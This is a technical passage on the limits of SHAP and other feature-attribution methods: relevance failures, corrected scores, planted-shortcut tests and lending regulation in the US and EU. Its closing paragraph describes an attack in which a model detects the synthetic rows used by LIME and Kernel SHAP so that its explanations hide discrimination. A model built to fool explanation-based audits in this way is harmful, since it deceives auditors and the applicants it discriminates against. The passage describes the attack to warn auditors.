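Their approach starts from sufficient sets. A set of features $S$ is sufficient for the prediction on a case $x$ if keeping those features at their values guarantees the prediction, whatever the others are:

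$$f(y) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } y \text{ with } y_S = x_S.$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) also give an equivalent definition of relevance in terms of edits. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a group of features that can change the prediction when edited together, and no smaller part of that group can. For "$a$ or $b$", the group contains both features, so the definition correctly counts these redundant features as relevant even though editing either one alone has no effect.

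Their main example is a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up:

- An honours student takes up 1 activity.
- A student who is not on the honours programme and studies arts takes up 7 activities if from an urban home and 4 otherwise.
- Any other student takes up 0.

The model predicts 1 for an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences. As long as she is an honours student, changing her home or subject doesn't change the prediction. Taking her off the honours programme changes it to 0. Honours status is therefore the only relevant feature.

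Marques-Silva and Huang calculate its SHAP score by treating all 12 combinations of feature values as equally likely. The average prediction is then 17/12, or about 1.42.

| Already known | $v$ before | $v$ with honours known | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| home | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| subject | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 |
| home and subject | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 |

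The weighted changes for the only relevant feature add up to exactly 0. The two irrelevant features, the urban home and the subject, get 0.083 and −0.5, so both outrank it.

The scores also depend on predictions for very different students. If the arts students outside the honours programme take up 2 or 3 activities instead of 4 or 7, the scores become 0.278 for honours, 0.028 for home and −0.222 for subject. Honours status now has the highest score, although nothing has changed for any honours student.

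A defender of SHAP can again reply that the scores explain a difference from an average, here between this student's 1 activity and the average of 1.42. She is below average partly because she studies sciences, which rules out the 4 or 7 activities of some arts students. Knowing her honours status lowers the expected number when her subject is unknown, because it also rules out those high numbers, but raises it once her subject is known.

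The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends explanation methods more generally. It uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for refusing to use these methods until someone has perfectly defined their target, and treats such criticisms mostly as guidance for future research. But someone who reads the student's chart as a list of what determined her prediction will still get it backwards.

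The criticism applies beyond one unusual tree. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) extend it to other families of classifiers with more than two feature values or classes, and Létoffé and colleagues give examples with continuous outputs.

It is harder to tell how often the problem matters. In the July talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) presented counts for all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In about 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one case. But each function has 16 cases, and the talk reports 105,184 such problems among all 1,048,576 cases, so they affect at most about 10% of cases. An irrelevant feature has the highest score in at most 0.2% of cases. Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so these percentages don't carry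 over to lending or medicine.

### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A feature now gets credit only when adding it to a set of features makes that set sufficient. Its score is provably 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and provably never negative. The scores stay the same if the model's other predictions change to different wrong answers, such as 2 and 3 activities instead of 4 and 7. The method also works for classes with no numerical order, such as types of disease, where an average output has no meaning.

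| Model and case | SHAP scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| student, first tree (honours, home, subject) | 0, 0.083, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| student, second tree | 0.278, 0.028, −0.222 | 1, 0, 0 |
| $a$ or $b$, both 1 | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $a$ and $b$, both 1 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.5, 0.5 |

As the last two rows show, the corrected scores are the same whether either feature alone is enough or the model needs both, but the edits distinguish the two cases. The scores also leave out the direction and size of an effect, because a change from 1 activity to 0 counts as much as a change from 1 to 7.

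Models that predict numbers also need a rule for when two outputs count as the same. The 2025 paper uses the tree with features $p$ and $q$ from the first section and treats outputs as equal if they differ by at most 0.5. But when $q = 1$, the possible outputs are 1 and 1.5, so $q$ alone is sufficient as well. Both features are then relevant and get 0.5 each, so the example no longer works. The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues requires exact equality for this tree, which gives $p$ a score of 1 and $q$ a score of 0. But if a model's output is continuous, exact equality would make almost every feature relevant, since nearly any edit changes the output slightly.

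Sufficiency also covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. A feature therefore counts as relevant even if changing it affects the model's output only in such combinations.

These scores are hard to compute exactly. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that no score that respects relevance can be tractable in general, because even deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for some very simple classifiers. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) therefore built nuSHAP, a program that estimates the scores from random orders of the features. It judges whether a set of features is sufficient from a sample of rows instead of the whole model. The set counts as sufficient unless some row in the sample matches the case on all of those features but has a different prediction.

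This shortcut makes the result depend on the sample, and Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that it is accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. For example, if nobody else in the sample earns exactly what the applicant earns, the sample contains no counterexample to the claim that income alone guarantees the decision. If the same is true of every feature, each one counts as sufficient by itself and they all get the same score. Accepting near matches helps, but then the scores depend on how close a match must be.

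Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets, using the rows that SHAP had queried as the sample. They scored how closely the tops of the two rankings agreed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 for a decision tree that classified iris flowers, 0.37 for a logistic regression on census data and 0 for a network that read handwritten digits. They see essentially no correlation in these results, but that is true of the digits and not of the irises. Low agreement shows that the two definitions lead to different rankings, but not which one suits the user's question. In the July 2026 talk, Marques-Silva still described nuSHAP as a prototype.

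Létoffé and colleagues also propose a simpler change that works with existing software. The analyst replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction is the same as for the explained case and 0 otherwise, then runs ordinary SHAP. In both student trees, honours status then gets a score of 0.5 and the other features get 0. On six small decision trees with 112 cases in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did. The change doesn't help with models that already output only 0 or 1. For "$a$ or $b$", the replaced output is the same as the original, so the scores are too.

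### Which edit to try next

The SHAP scores and edits in this table are for a single case. Several readings can be true at once, so the next edit may only narrow them down.

| Pattern | Likely readings | Next edit |
|---|---|---|
| High SHAP score, but editing the feature changes nothing | Another feature can replace it; the edit missed a cut-off; the chart shows conditional SHAP and the model ignores the field | Sweep the feature over its range. If the output stays flat, change other high-scoring features and sweep again |
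| SHAP score near 0, but the edit changes the output | The value is close to average; effects of opposite sign cancel, as in the student tree | Try several background values, first with the other features unchanged and then with some of them replaced |
| SHAP score and edit point in opposite directions | The edit and SHAP use different comparisons; the output both rises and falls over the feature's range | Average over background values, then sweep the feature |
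| Two linked features have large scores of opposite sign | Their weights offset each other; the model behaves erratically when the link breaks | Change both together and keep the link intact |
| A single edit changes the output, but a coupled edit does not | The two changes cancel; the effect occurs only in unrealistic rows | Change each field by a small, realistic amount and compare with matched real cases |
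| Editing a field changes nothing, but similar people with another value get different predictions | The model uses a proxy; the people differ in other ways | Keep the field unchanged and edit the suspected proxy, then the other differences one at a time |

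## Test the method where the right answer is known

Editing the inputs can expose a wrong explanation only if the analyst suspects the right feature. Nobody has a full list of what a real model relies on, so a feature that the explanation left out is easy to overlook. To find out how often a method misses features, researchers build a case where the answer is known. They plant a shortcut in the training data, switch it on and off in the inputs to confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the explanation gives it a high score. They also explain a model that doesn't use the shortcut, because a method that scores the shortcut highly for every model can't show which ones use it.

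### A planted shortcut in loan data

Suppose half of the loans in a lender's dataset defaulted. An analyst adds a meaningless yes-or-no field called "branch code" and trains three kinds of model:

- The confounded model learns from data in which the code is 1 for 80% of defaulters and 20% of repayers.
- The balanced model learns from data in which the code is 1 for a random half of each group.
- The clean model learns from data in which the code is always 0.

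In the first dataset, a code of 1 is four times as common among defaulters as among repayers, and the reverse is true for a code of 0. If the code is otherwise random, the best model adds $\ln 4 = 1.39$ to the log-odds of default when the code is 1 and subtracts 1.39 when it is 0. The correct marginal SHAP scores are calculated from these values, using the same background data for every model. Half of the codes in that background data are 1.

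| Model | Change in log-odds when the code goes from 0 to 1 | Correct score for a code of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| confounded | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| balanced | 0 | 0 |
| clean, decision tree | 0 | 0 |
| clean, neural network | perhaps 0.3 | 0.15 |

The last row is included because a neural network starts with random weights. If the code is always 0 in the training data, training does little to correct its weight, so the network may respond when a 1 appears, even though the shortcut was absent from training. The analyst therefore has to find the right answer by switching the code rather than by looking up how the data were made.

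Conditional SHAP can fail this test, because the code in the confounded data also carries information about income and debt.

Dembinsky and colleagues used another method to confirm that models relied on the shortcut in the clothing images described earlier. They compared each model's accuracy on images that showed only the clothing with its accuracy on images that showed only the shortcut. When the shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, their standard convolutional network was more accurate with the square alone than with the clothing alone, whether the square had matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. This method works when the shortcut can be cut out of the image, but less well for a colour tint over the whole picture, which they also tested, because the tint and the clothing share the same pixels.

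### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In 2019, researchers found that a classifier of horses and cars was relying on a photographer's watermark, a well-known success for explanation methods. The watermark was highlighted in the model's attribution maps, which colour each pixel by its score. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark even if the model had not relied on it.

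They took 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs and made three datasets. In the first, a translucent logo appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on a random half of all pictures, and in the third it never appeared. They trained convolutional networks on each dataset and tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table gives the AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used earlier), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

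| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark at random | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| at random | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| never | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks' scores fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class, so they had been relying on it.

Clark and colleagues then explained each test picture with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, an approximation for neural networks. Ignoring signs, they divided the average attribution of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was typically about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it. Since the watermark covers 12% of the picture, a ratio of 2 means it received about 24% of all the attribution.

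The ratio was high for all three kinds of network. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. The kind of training explained only 2% to 3% when the confounded and balanced networks were compared. The ratio was highest for the networks trained without watermarks. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model.

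It is therefore a mistake to conclude from a highlighted watermark that the model has learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues go further and argue that the attributions hardly reflect the model at all. This stronger claim depends on whether the other networks actually ignored the watermark.

### Did the other networks respond to it?

The networks that had never seen a watermark still responded to it. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared at random and to 0.85 when most of them were on dogs. The larger drop suggests that the watermark pushed pictures towards "cat", although the results varied considerably between training runs. For these networks, a high attribution to the watermark can be faithful without indicating a shortcut, like the score of 0.15 in the loan example.

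The balanced networks are harder to judge. Their AUROC stayed at about 0.89 everywhere, so the watermark did not consistently push their predictions in one direction, but it could still have moved individual predictions up or down. A network may also use the watermark's pixels to infer what is underneath, much as the parcel model subtracts the weight of the packaging. The ratio also ignores signs, so two pixels with scores of +3 and −3 count as 6, even if their effects cancel.

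A fairer test would use the pairs of pictures that Clark and colleagues already had. Integrated Gradients compares a picture with a reference picture, called the baseline, and its scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two. Clark and colleagues used a black picture, with every value set to zero, as the baseline. If the baseline were instead the same photograph without the watermark, the scores would add up to the change in output that the watermark caused. The analyst could then see whether that change was large for the confounded networks and small for the balanced ones.

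The black baseline also helps to explain their most striking result. They reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant white rather than black, and repeated the experiment. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution of the area it covered instead of raising it.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.9, and a model adds 0.5 times the brightness to its output. Compared with black, the pixel gets a score of 0.45. In the reversed code its value is 0.1, and the equivalent model subtracts 0.5 times that value, so the score is −0.05. The model treats the picture as before, but the score changes because a baseline of zeros now means a white picture, and the pixel is nearly white. Some of what Clark and colleagues call salience therefore comes from the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, Integrated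 Gradients gives black pixels a score of 0 however much the model relies on them.

The same choice can hide evidence that comes from something being absent. For a confounded network, a missing watermark is a sign of a cat, but the area where the mark would be got only average attribution. A black picture has no watermark either, so comparing an unmarked photograph with it can't show that the mark is missing. In the loan example, by contrast, half of the background rows have a code of 1, so an applicant with a code of 0 gets a score of −1.39.

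Clark and colleagues found much the same when they changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. They tested one type of network with each method's default settings, so other networks or baselines could give different results.

### Shortcuts the user doesn't know about

Clark and colleagues knew where to look, but someone inspecting a new model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had already studied this harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

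To confirm that a model relied on the planted signal, they took images without it that the model had not put in the linked class $j$. They then added the signal and measured

$$P(\text{prediction becomes } j \mid \text{prediction was not } j \text{ before}).$$

They called a model spurious if this value was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Few studies that plant a shortcut test so directly whether the model relies on it.

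Next, they compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A good method should come close to the ideal map for a spurious model and stay far from it for a normal one. These are the results for images with the hospital tag:

| Images and method | Spurious model | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
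| hands, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| hands, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| hands, Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| dogs, plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| dogs, Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods partly separated the two models on the hand X-rays but barely did on the dog photographs, where the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more for the model that did not rely on it. Some of this highlighting may be faithful to the model, since a tag can shift a normal model's probabilities without changing its decisions. But a user who saw only one of these maps couldn't tell which model it came from. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

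Guided Backprop scored highest in every row, for the normal models as well. Adebayo and other colleagues introduced a simpler test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed, which fits its high scores for both kinds of model here.

Adebayo and colleagues imitated a user who doesn't know about the signal by comparing the two models' maps on images without it. For the tag, three of the four methods gave similarities between 0.32 and 0.42. The researchers conclude that the maps would not alert anyone, but on their own scale values up to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. However, a user who has only one of the models can't make that comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. An analyst who explains only ordinary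 cases may therefore never see the shortcut, however good the method is. Explaining the model's confident mistakes gives a better chance of finding it, because a shortcut often causes errors when it appears with the wrong class.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the spurious model, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. It was 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad attribution maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The maps made people less confident in the model, but not enough to reject it.

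Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. This group had received the warning and saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly the output responds to a concept a person chose in advance, such as stripes. The warning mattered, because the group that saw TCAV scores without it also had a median of 3. TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of, so it has the same weakness as editing.

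### Inserted and deleted words in GPT-2

A similar test for text makes a single known change to a sentence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) used 100 minimal pairs. The researchers made some pairs by deleting the only positive or negative word from a film review sentence, and others by adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence.

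SHAP scored features inside a language model, GPT-2 Small, rather than the words themselves. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of mostly inactive features, produced 32,768 features from one layer. A small classifier, called a probe, used these features to predict whether a review was positive, and SHAP estimated how much each feature contributed to that prediction.

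If SHAP works here, features whose activity changed between the two sentences should get larger scores than unchanged features picked at random. A changed feature had the higher score 79% of the time for insertions (an AUROC of 0.79), but only 52% of the time for deletions, hardly better than chance. Yet the deletions did affect GPT-2's output, since the probability of "wonderful" as the next word, relative to "awful", moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletion pairs, compared with 70% of insertion pairs.

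The study suggests that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that the scores seem to describe the edited sentence, in which the deleted word's features are no longer active. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 in a linear probe and an average activity of 0.1. If the word "dreadful" raises its activity to 3, its score is 2 × (3 − 0.1) = 5.8. Deleting the word lowers the activity to 0 and the score to −0.2. If that is what happened, explaining the sentence that contains the word is a better way to find out what the word does.

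The 0.79 also needs some caution. SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 other sentences did equally well, so the result may only show that sentiment words affect features that matter in most reviews. The inserted clause comes at the end of the sentence, where the study measures GPT-2's activity, so it probably changes that activity more than a deletion in the middle does.

This test covers only one task and one layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. SHAP explained the probe, but the researchers measured the effects of features on GPT-2. An explanation perfectly faithful to the probe could still do badly if GPT-2 uses the features differently from the probe.

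### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

If SHAP and another method rank the same features at the top, that doesn't confirm that either is right. In the GPT-2 study, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well on how important the features were to a probe with one hidden layer, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. But none of the three had a correlation above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, the weak match already reported for SHAP.

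One reason is that these methods share much of their mathematics. For a linear model, all three reduce to the linear SHAP formula given earlier if they use the same average as the reference. As expected, the study's linear probe gave a correlation of exactly 1. This agreement confirms that the researchers programmed the formula correctly, but it provides no more evidence about GPT-2 than one method alone would.

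Different methods can also make the same mistakes. In the watermark study, all five methods highlighted the logo for all three kinds of network, so their agreement would have made a user more confident in a shortcut that two of the three kinds didn't have. Kernel SHAP and permutation importance also share a weakness, since both run the model on hybrid rows.

Disagreement between explanation methods is more useful than agreement. If two methods meant to answer the same question rank different features first, at least one of them is wrong or is using a different comparison, and editing the inputs can often show which. FinRegLab's suggestion that lenders compare explanation tools with one another makes sense as a way to find such conflicts, but it can't replace testing the explanations against the model's behaviour.

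### Where explanations did track the shortcut

Two 2026 studies report much better results with planted shortcuts. Both use methods that change the input and measure what happens.

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) scores a concept such as "smiling" by hiding it in photographs and measuring how far the output of the model being explained falls. A second model, which links pictures to text, finds photographs of smiling people and locates the mouth, which the method then covers. The concept's score is the average fall over up to 50 photographs, divided by its standard deviation.

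They planted a coloured block for each class in 0% to 100% of the training pictures, in steps of 10%, and trained a new classifier each time. As the classifiers came to rely on the block, their use of real concepts should have declined. The average size of the scores for real concepts fell with it, with correlations of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42.

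This test is indirect, because the method only had to give lower scores to everything except the block, not find the block itself. A classifier that gets ordinary pictures wrong may respond less to anything in them, so a user could not conclude from falling scores that a shortcut was the cause, or identify which shortcut it was. Each correlation is also based on only 11 classifiers.

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, did ask their method to find the shortcut. They studied classifiers that read an image together with a text. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), uses generative models to edit the image and the text until the prediction changes, and then tries every mixture of the originals and the edits. Suppose this gives the following log-odds for the original prediction:

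| Image | Text | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 4.0 |
| original | edited | 3.5 |
| edited | original | −2.0 |
| edited | edited | −2.5 |

Restoring only the image raises the log-odds from −2.5 to 3.5, so the image gets 6. Restoring only the text raises them to −2.0, so the text gets 0.5. Restoring both raises them by 6.5, the sum of the two, so the interaction gets 0. The method then compares these scores with those of other inputs. If most predictions depend mainly on the text, one that depends almost entirely on the image stands out, and the edit shows which part of the image to inspect.

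Hasić and colleagues planted a small corner mark or a line of text in pictures of digits with short records, and a hospital marker in chest X-rays with reports. They kept only those test cases in which the classifier followed the shortcut against the other evidence. This is how well each method separated these cases from ones without a shortcut:

| Method | AUROC, digits | AUROC, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
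| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 |

InterSHAP also separates the contributions of image, text and interaction. It did as well as CMA without generating any edits, but it doesn't show where in the image the shortcut is. Kernel SHAP scored small parts of the input, and Hasić and colleagues combined these scores into one total for the image and one for the text. When a classifier had learned to use only the text, Kernel SHAP still gave the image the larger total in 60% of cases. One possible reason is that the totals ignored whether scores were positive or negative, so small errors in many parts of the image added up.

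CMA was also much better than Kernel SHAP at locating the hospital marker. The area it edited scored 0.84 for overlap with the marker, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.14 for Kernel SHAP.

These tests were easier than the watermark study in some ways. Choosing between image and text is simpler than choosing among thousands of pixels. The shortcuts were also rare, appearing in 2% of the digit inputs and 6% of the X-rays, so a prediction that used one looked unusual. Clark and colleagues, by contrast, put their watermark on half of all training pictures. A classifier that always used it would have no unusual predictions to flag, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss common shortcuts. The tests were also small, with at most 15 cases of each kind for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. Even if a method detects ten out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for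 its true detection rate extends down to about 69%.

### How to test a method on your own kind of model

The test needs the training data and enough computing power to train several models. It leaves the model in use untouched.

1. **Plant the shortcut in copies of the data.** Link it to the outcome in one copy, as with the branch code, and assign it at random in another. Leave a third copy without it. Try several strengths, such as a match with the outcome in 60%, 80% and 95% of rows.
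2. **Train several models on each copy,** with the settings of the model in use. One model per copy is not enough, because training is partly random.
3. **Switch the shortcut on and off in test cases and record the change in output.** Do this for every model, including those that should ignore it. If the confounded model doesn't respond, the shortcut is too weak, and no method should find it.
4. **Explain the same cases with the exact software and settings that produced the real chart.** Include cases in which the shortcut points to the wrong outcome, and cases in which it is absent.
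5. **Compare the scores with the measured changes.** For marginal SHAP, use the replacement effect, so that the comparison is the same on both sides. Keep the signs.
6. **Count false alarms as carefully as detections.** An AUROC is a convenient summary. Here it is the chance that the shortcut ranks higher in a random explanation of a confounded model than in one of a balanced model.
7. **Show some of the charts to a colleague who doesn't know what you planted,** and ask what the model relies on. Mix in charts from balanced models.

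Suppose the branch code is among the top three features in 92 of 100 explanations of confounded models and 70 of 100 explanations of balanced models. A high rank is then poor evidence of a shortcut. A reader who thought both kinds of model equally likely before seeing a high rank should put the chance of a shortcut at 92/(92 + 70), or 57%. If the branch code ranked that high in only 4 of the 100 explanations of balanced models, the chance would be 96%.

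When the test goes badly, the measured changes in output help show why. If SHAP gives the code a high score but changing the code doesn't affect the balanced model's output, the software may be calculating conditional SHAP or using too few samples. If the output does change, the explanation may be right and the training may have gone wrong.

### Natural shortcuts

A method that misses an obvious planted shortcut is unlikely to find a subtle one. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because planted shortcuts are usually easier to find than natural ones. Whoever plants a shortcut knows that it exists, can switch it on and off, and normally makes it independent of the real evidence. A natural shortcut such as postcode is correlated with income, debt and age. No single edit removes it from a real applicant's data, because a model can use it through several other fields at once.

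The branch code is too easy a test because it is linked to the other features only through the outcome. A harder version would set the code to 1 for applicants with a debt ratio above 40, flip it at random in 10% of rows, and then link it to the outcome. The method would then have to divide the credit between two correlated features. Switching the code while keeping the debt ratio fixed would still show how much the model relied on each.

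Some natural shortcuts are also impossible to recognise by eye. Neural networks can often recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan, although doctors generally can't say reliably which features reveal it. If the training data contain more women with Alzheimer's disease than men, a model may use signs of sex to diagnose the disease, and nobody would recognise those signs in an attribution map.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a test for such cases that doesn't require anyone to recognise the shortcut. In addition to the suspect model, they train two others on the same kind of scan. One learns to diagnose the disease from data in which it is equally common in both sexes, and the other learns to predict sex. They then divide the scans into regions and rank these by attribution for each model.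 If the suspect model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's but the balanced model's doesn't, the suspect model may be using sex. Because all three models see the same scans, a region that stands out in every map is less likely to cause a false alarm than if someone checked only the suspect model.

The comparison can only detect shortcuts linked to something recorded in the data, in this case each patient's sex. The evidence is also correlational, since two models can rely on the same region for different reasons. For example, the disease may shrink a part of the brain that also differs in size between men and women. The balanced model helps rule this out, but it may have been trained on fewer scans, which alone can change its ranking.

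## Decide what the explanation may be used for and report the checks

Even an explanation method that does well in tests makes some mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how the explanation is used. In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk to US insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) advises choosing an explanation method like a statistical model, by first working out what the job requires.

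### Debugging a model

A developer looking for faults can tolerate many false leads, because checking each one takes only an edit or two. In the planted-shortcut example, a highly ranked branch code had only a 57% chance of being a real shortcut. That is a poor basis for a refusal letter, but enough reason to change the field and run the model again.

An odd-looking chart can be useful because it may reveal a fault in the model. As Sheh points out, an explanation that matches the model but makes no sense in reality is a good explanation of a possibly bad model. A developer who adjusts the settings until the chart looks sensible may hide the fault.

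Missed faults are worse than false leads, since nobody follows up a feature with a low score. The developer should therefore use marginal SHAP, explain the model's confident mistakes as well as ordinary cases, and edit some low-scoring features too. After a repair, the developer should repeat the edits on the new model, which may rely on a correlated field instead.

### Giving reasons for a refusal in the United States

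An applicant can't run the lender's model, so the lender has to catch any errors before sending the letter. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant (CFPB, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*). A lender that refuses credit must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

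The CFPB's official interpretation doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter can say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Small errors in a SHAP score therefore do no harm, and neither does swapping the order of two reasons that both appear in the letter. But the lender may list only factors that its system scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. It must disclose a principal reason such as the age of a car even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

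Conditional SHAP is unsuitable here because it can credit a field that the model ignores. Even a perfect explanation of the model can give the wrong reasons if something else decided the case. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason, whatever the model's score. If an applicant passes the model but a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment.

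The two comparison groups that the CFPB accepts correspond to two choices of background data. In an additive model, marginal SHAP makes exactly the comparison that the interpretation describes. The choice of group can change the leading reason. In the earlier credit model with a cutoff of 0.30, suppose that applicants who only just passed average a debt ratio of 42 and 0.3 late payments.

| Background data | Score of debt ratio | Score of late payments |
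|---|---|---|
| all applicants | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| applicants who only just passed | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Either feature can come first, so the letter should name both.

A background drawn from the training data may match neither group, because default models usually learn from loans the lender granted. Nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The CFPB accepts other methods only if they produce substantially similar results, so a lender that uses training rows as background should check that its results are similar. Interactions are also a problem, because the CFPB's interpretation compares scores factor by factor and has no rule for dividing a joint effect.

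In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and said that failing to understand their own model was no defence. In a note, it added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that "creditors must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". It warned that such validation may be impossible with less interpretable models.

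The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the proper use of sample forms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The agency withdrew nearly 70 documents that day, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push* (2025), and its stated reasons included compliance burdens and overlap with other regulators. The regulation and its official interpretation remain. Lenders are no longer explicitly told to validate post-hoc explanations, but they must still give accurate reasons, and they can't know the reasons are accurate without some form of validation.

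### Giving reasons in the European Union

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. The deployer, here the lender, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies even if a person took part in the decision, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, whereas Article 22 of the EU's data protection law covers only fully automated decisions.

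In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The postponed requirements include Article 13, which requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output, and Article 26(11), which requires the lender to tell people that it is using such a system.

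The start date for Article 86 is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. However, section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until those rules apply, and that the right to an explanation doesn't apply until then either.

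### Auditing for discrimination

An audit that wrongly clears a model can leave discrimination in place for years, whereas a false alarm leads to more investigation. A SHAP score of zero for sex isn't enough to clear a model, since the network that Frye and colleagues retrained had such a score and still made almost the same predictions as before. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that no post-hoc method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. One reason they give is that certification would need causal assumptions, because data alone can't show how a protected trait influences the other fields.

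Developers can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits the unrealistic rows on which LIME and Kernel SHAP run a model. Suppose a dishonest lender builds a model that detects these rows. It refuses women on realistic rows and judges by income on all others. If most of the rows used for the explanation are unrealistic, the explanation mainly reflects the income rule. An auditor who takes real applicants and changes only the field for sex will usually stay among realistic rows, where the decision changes and reveals that the model uses sex.

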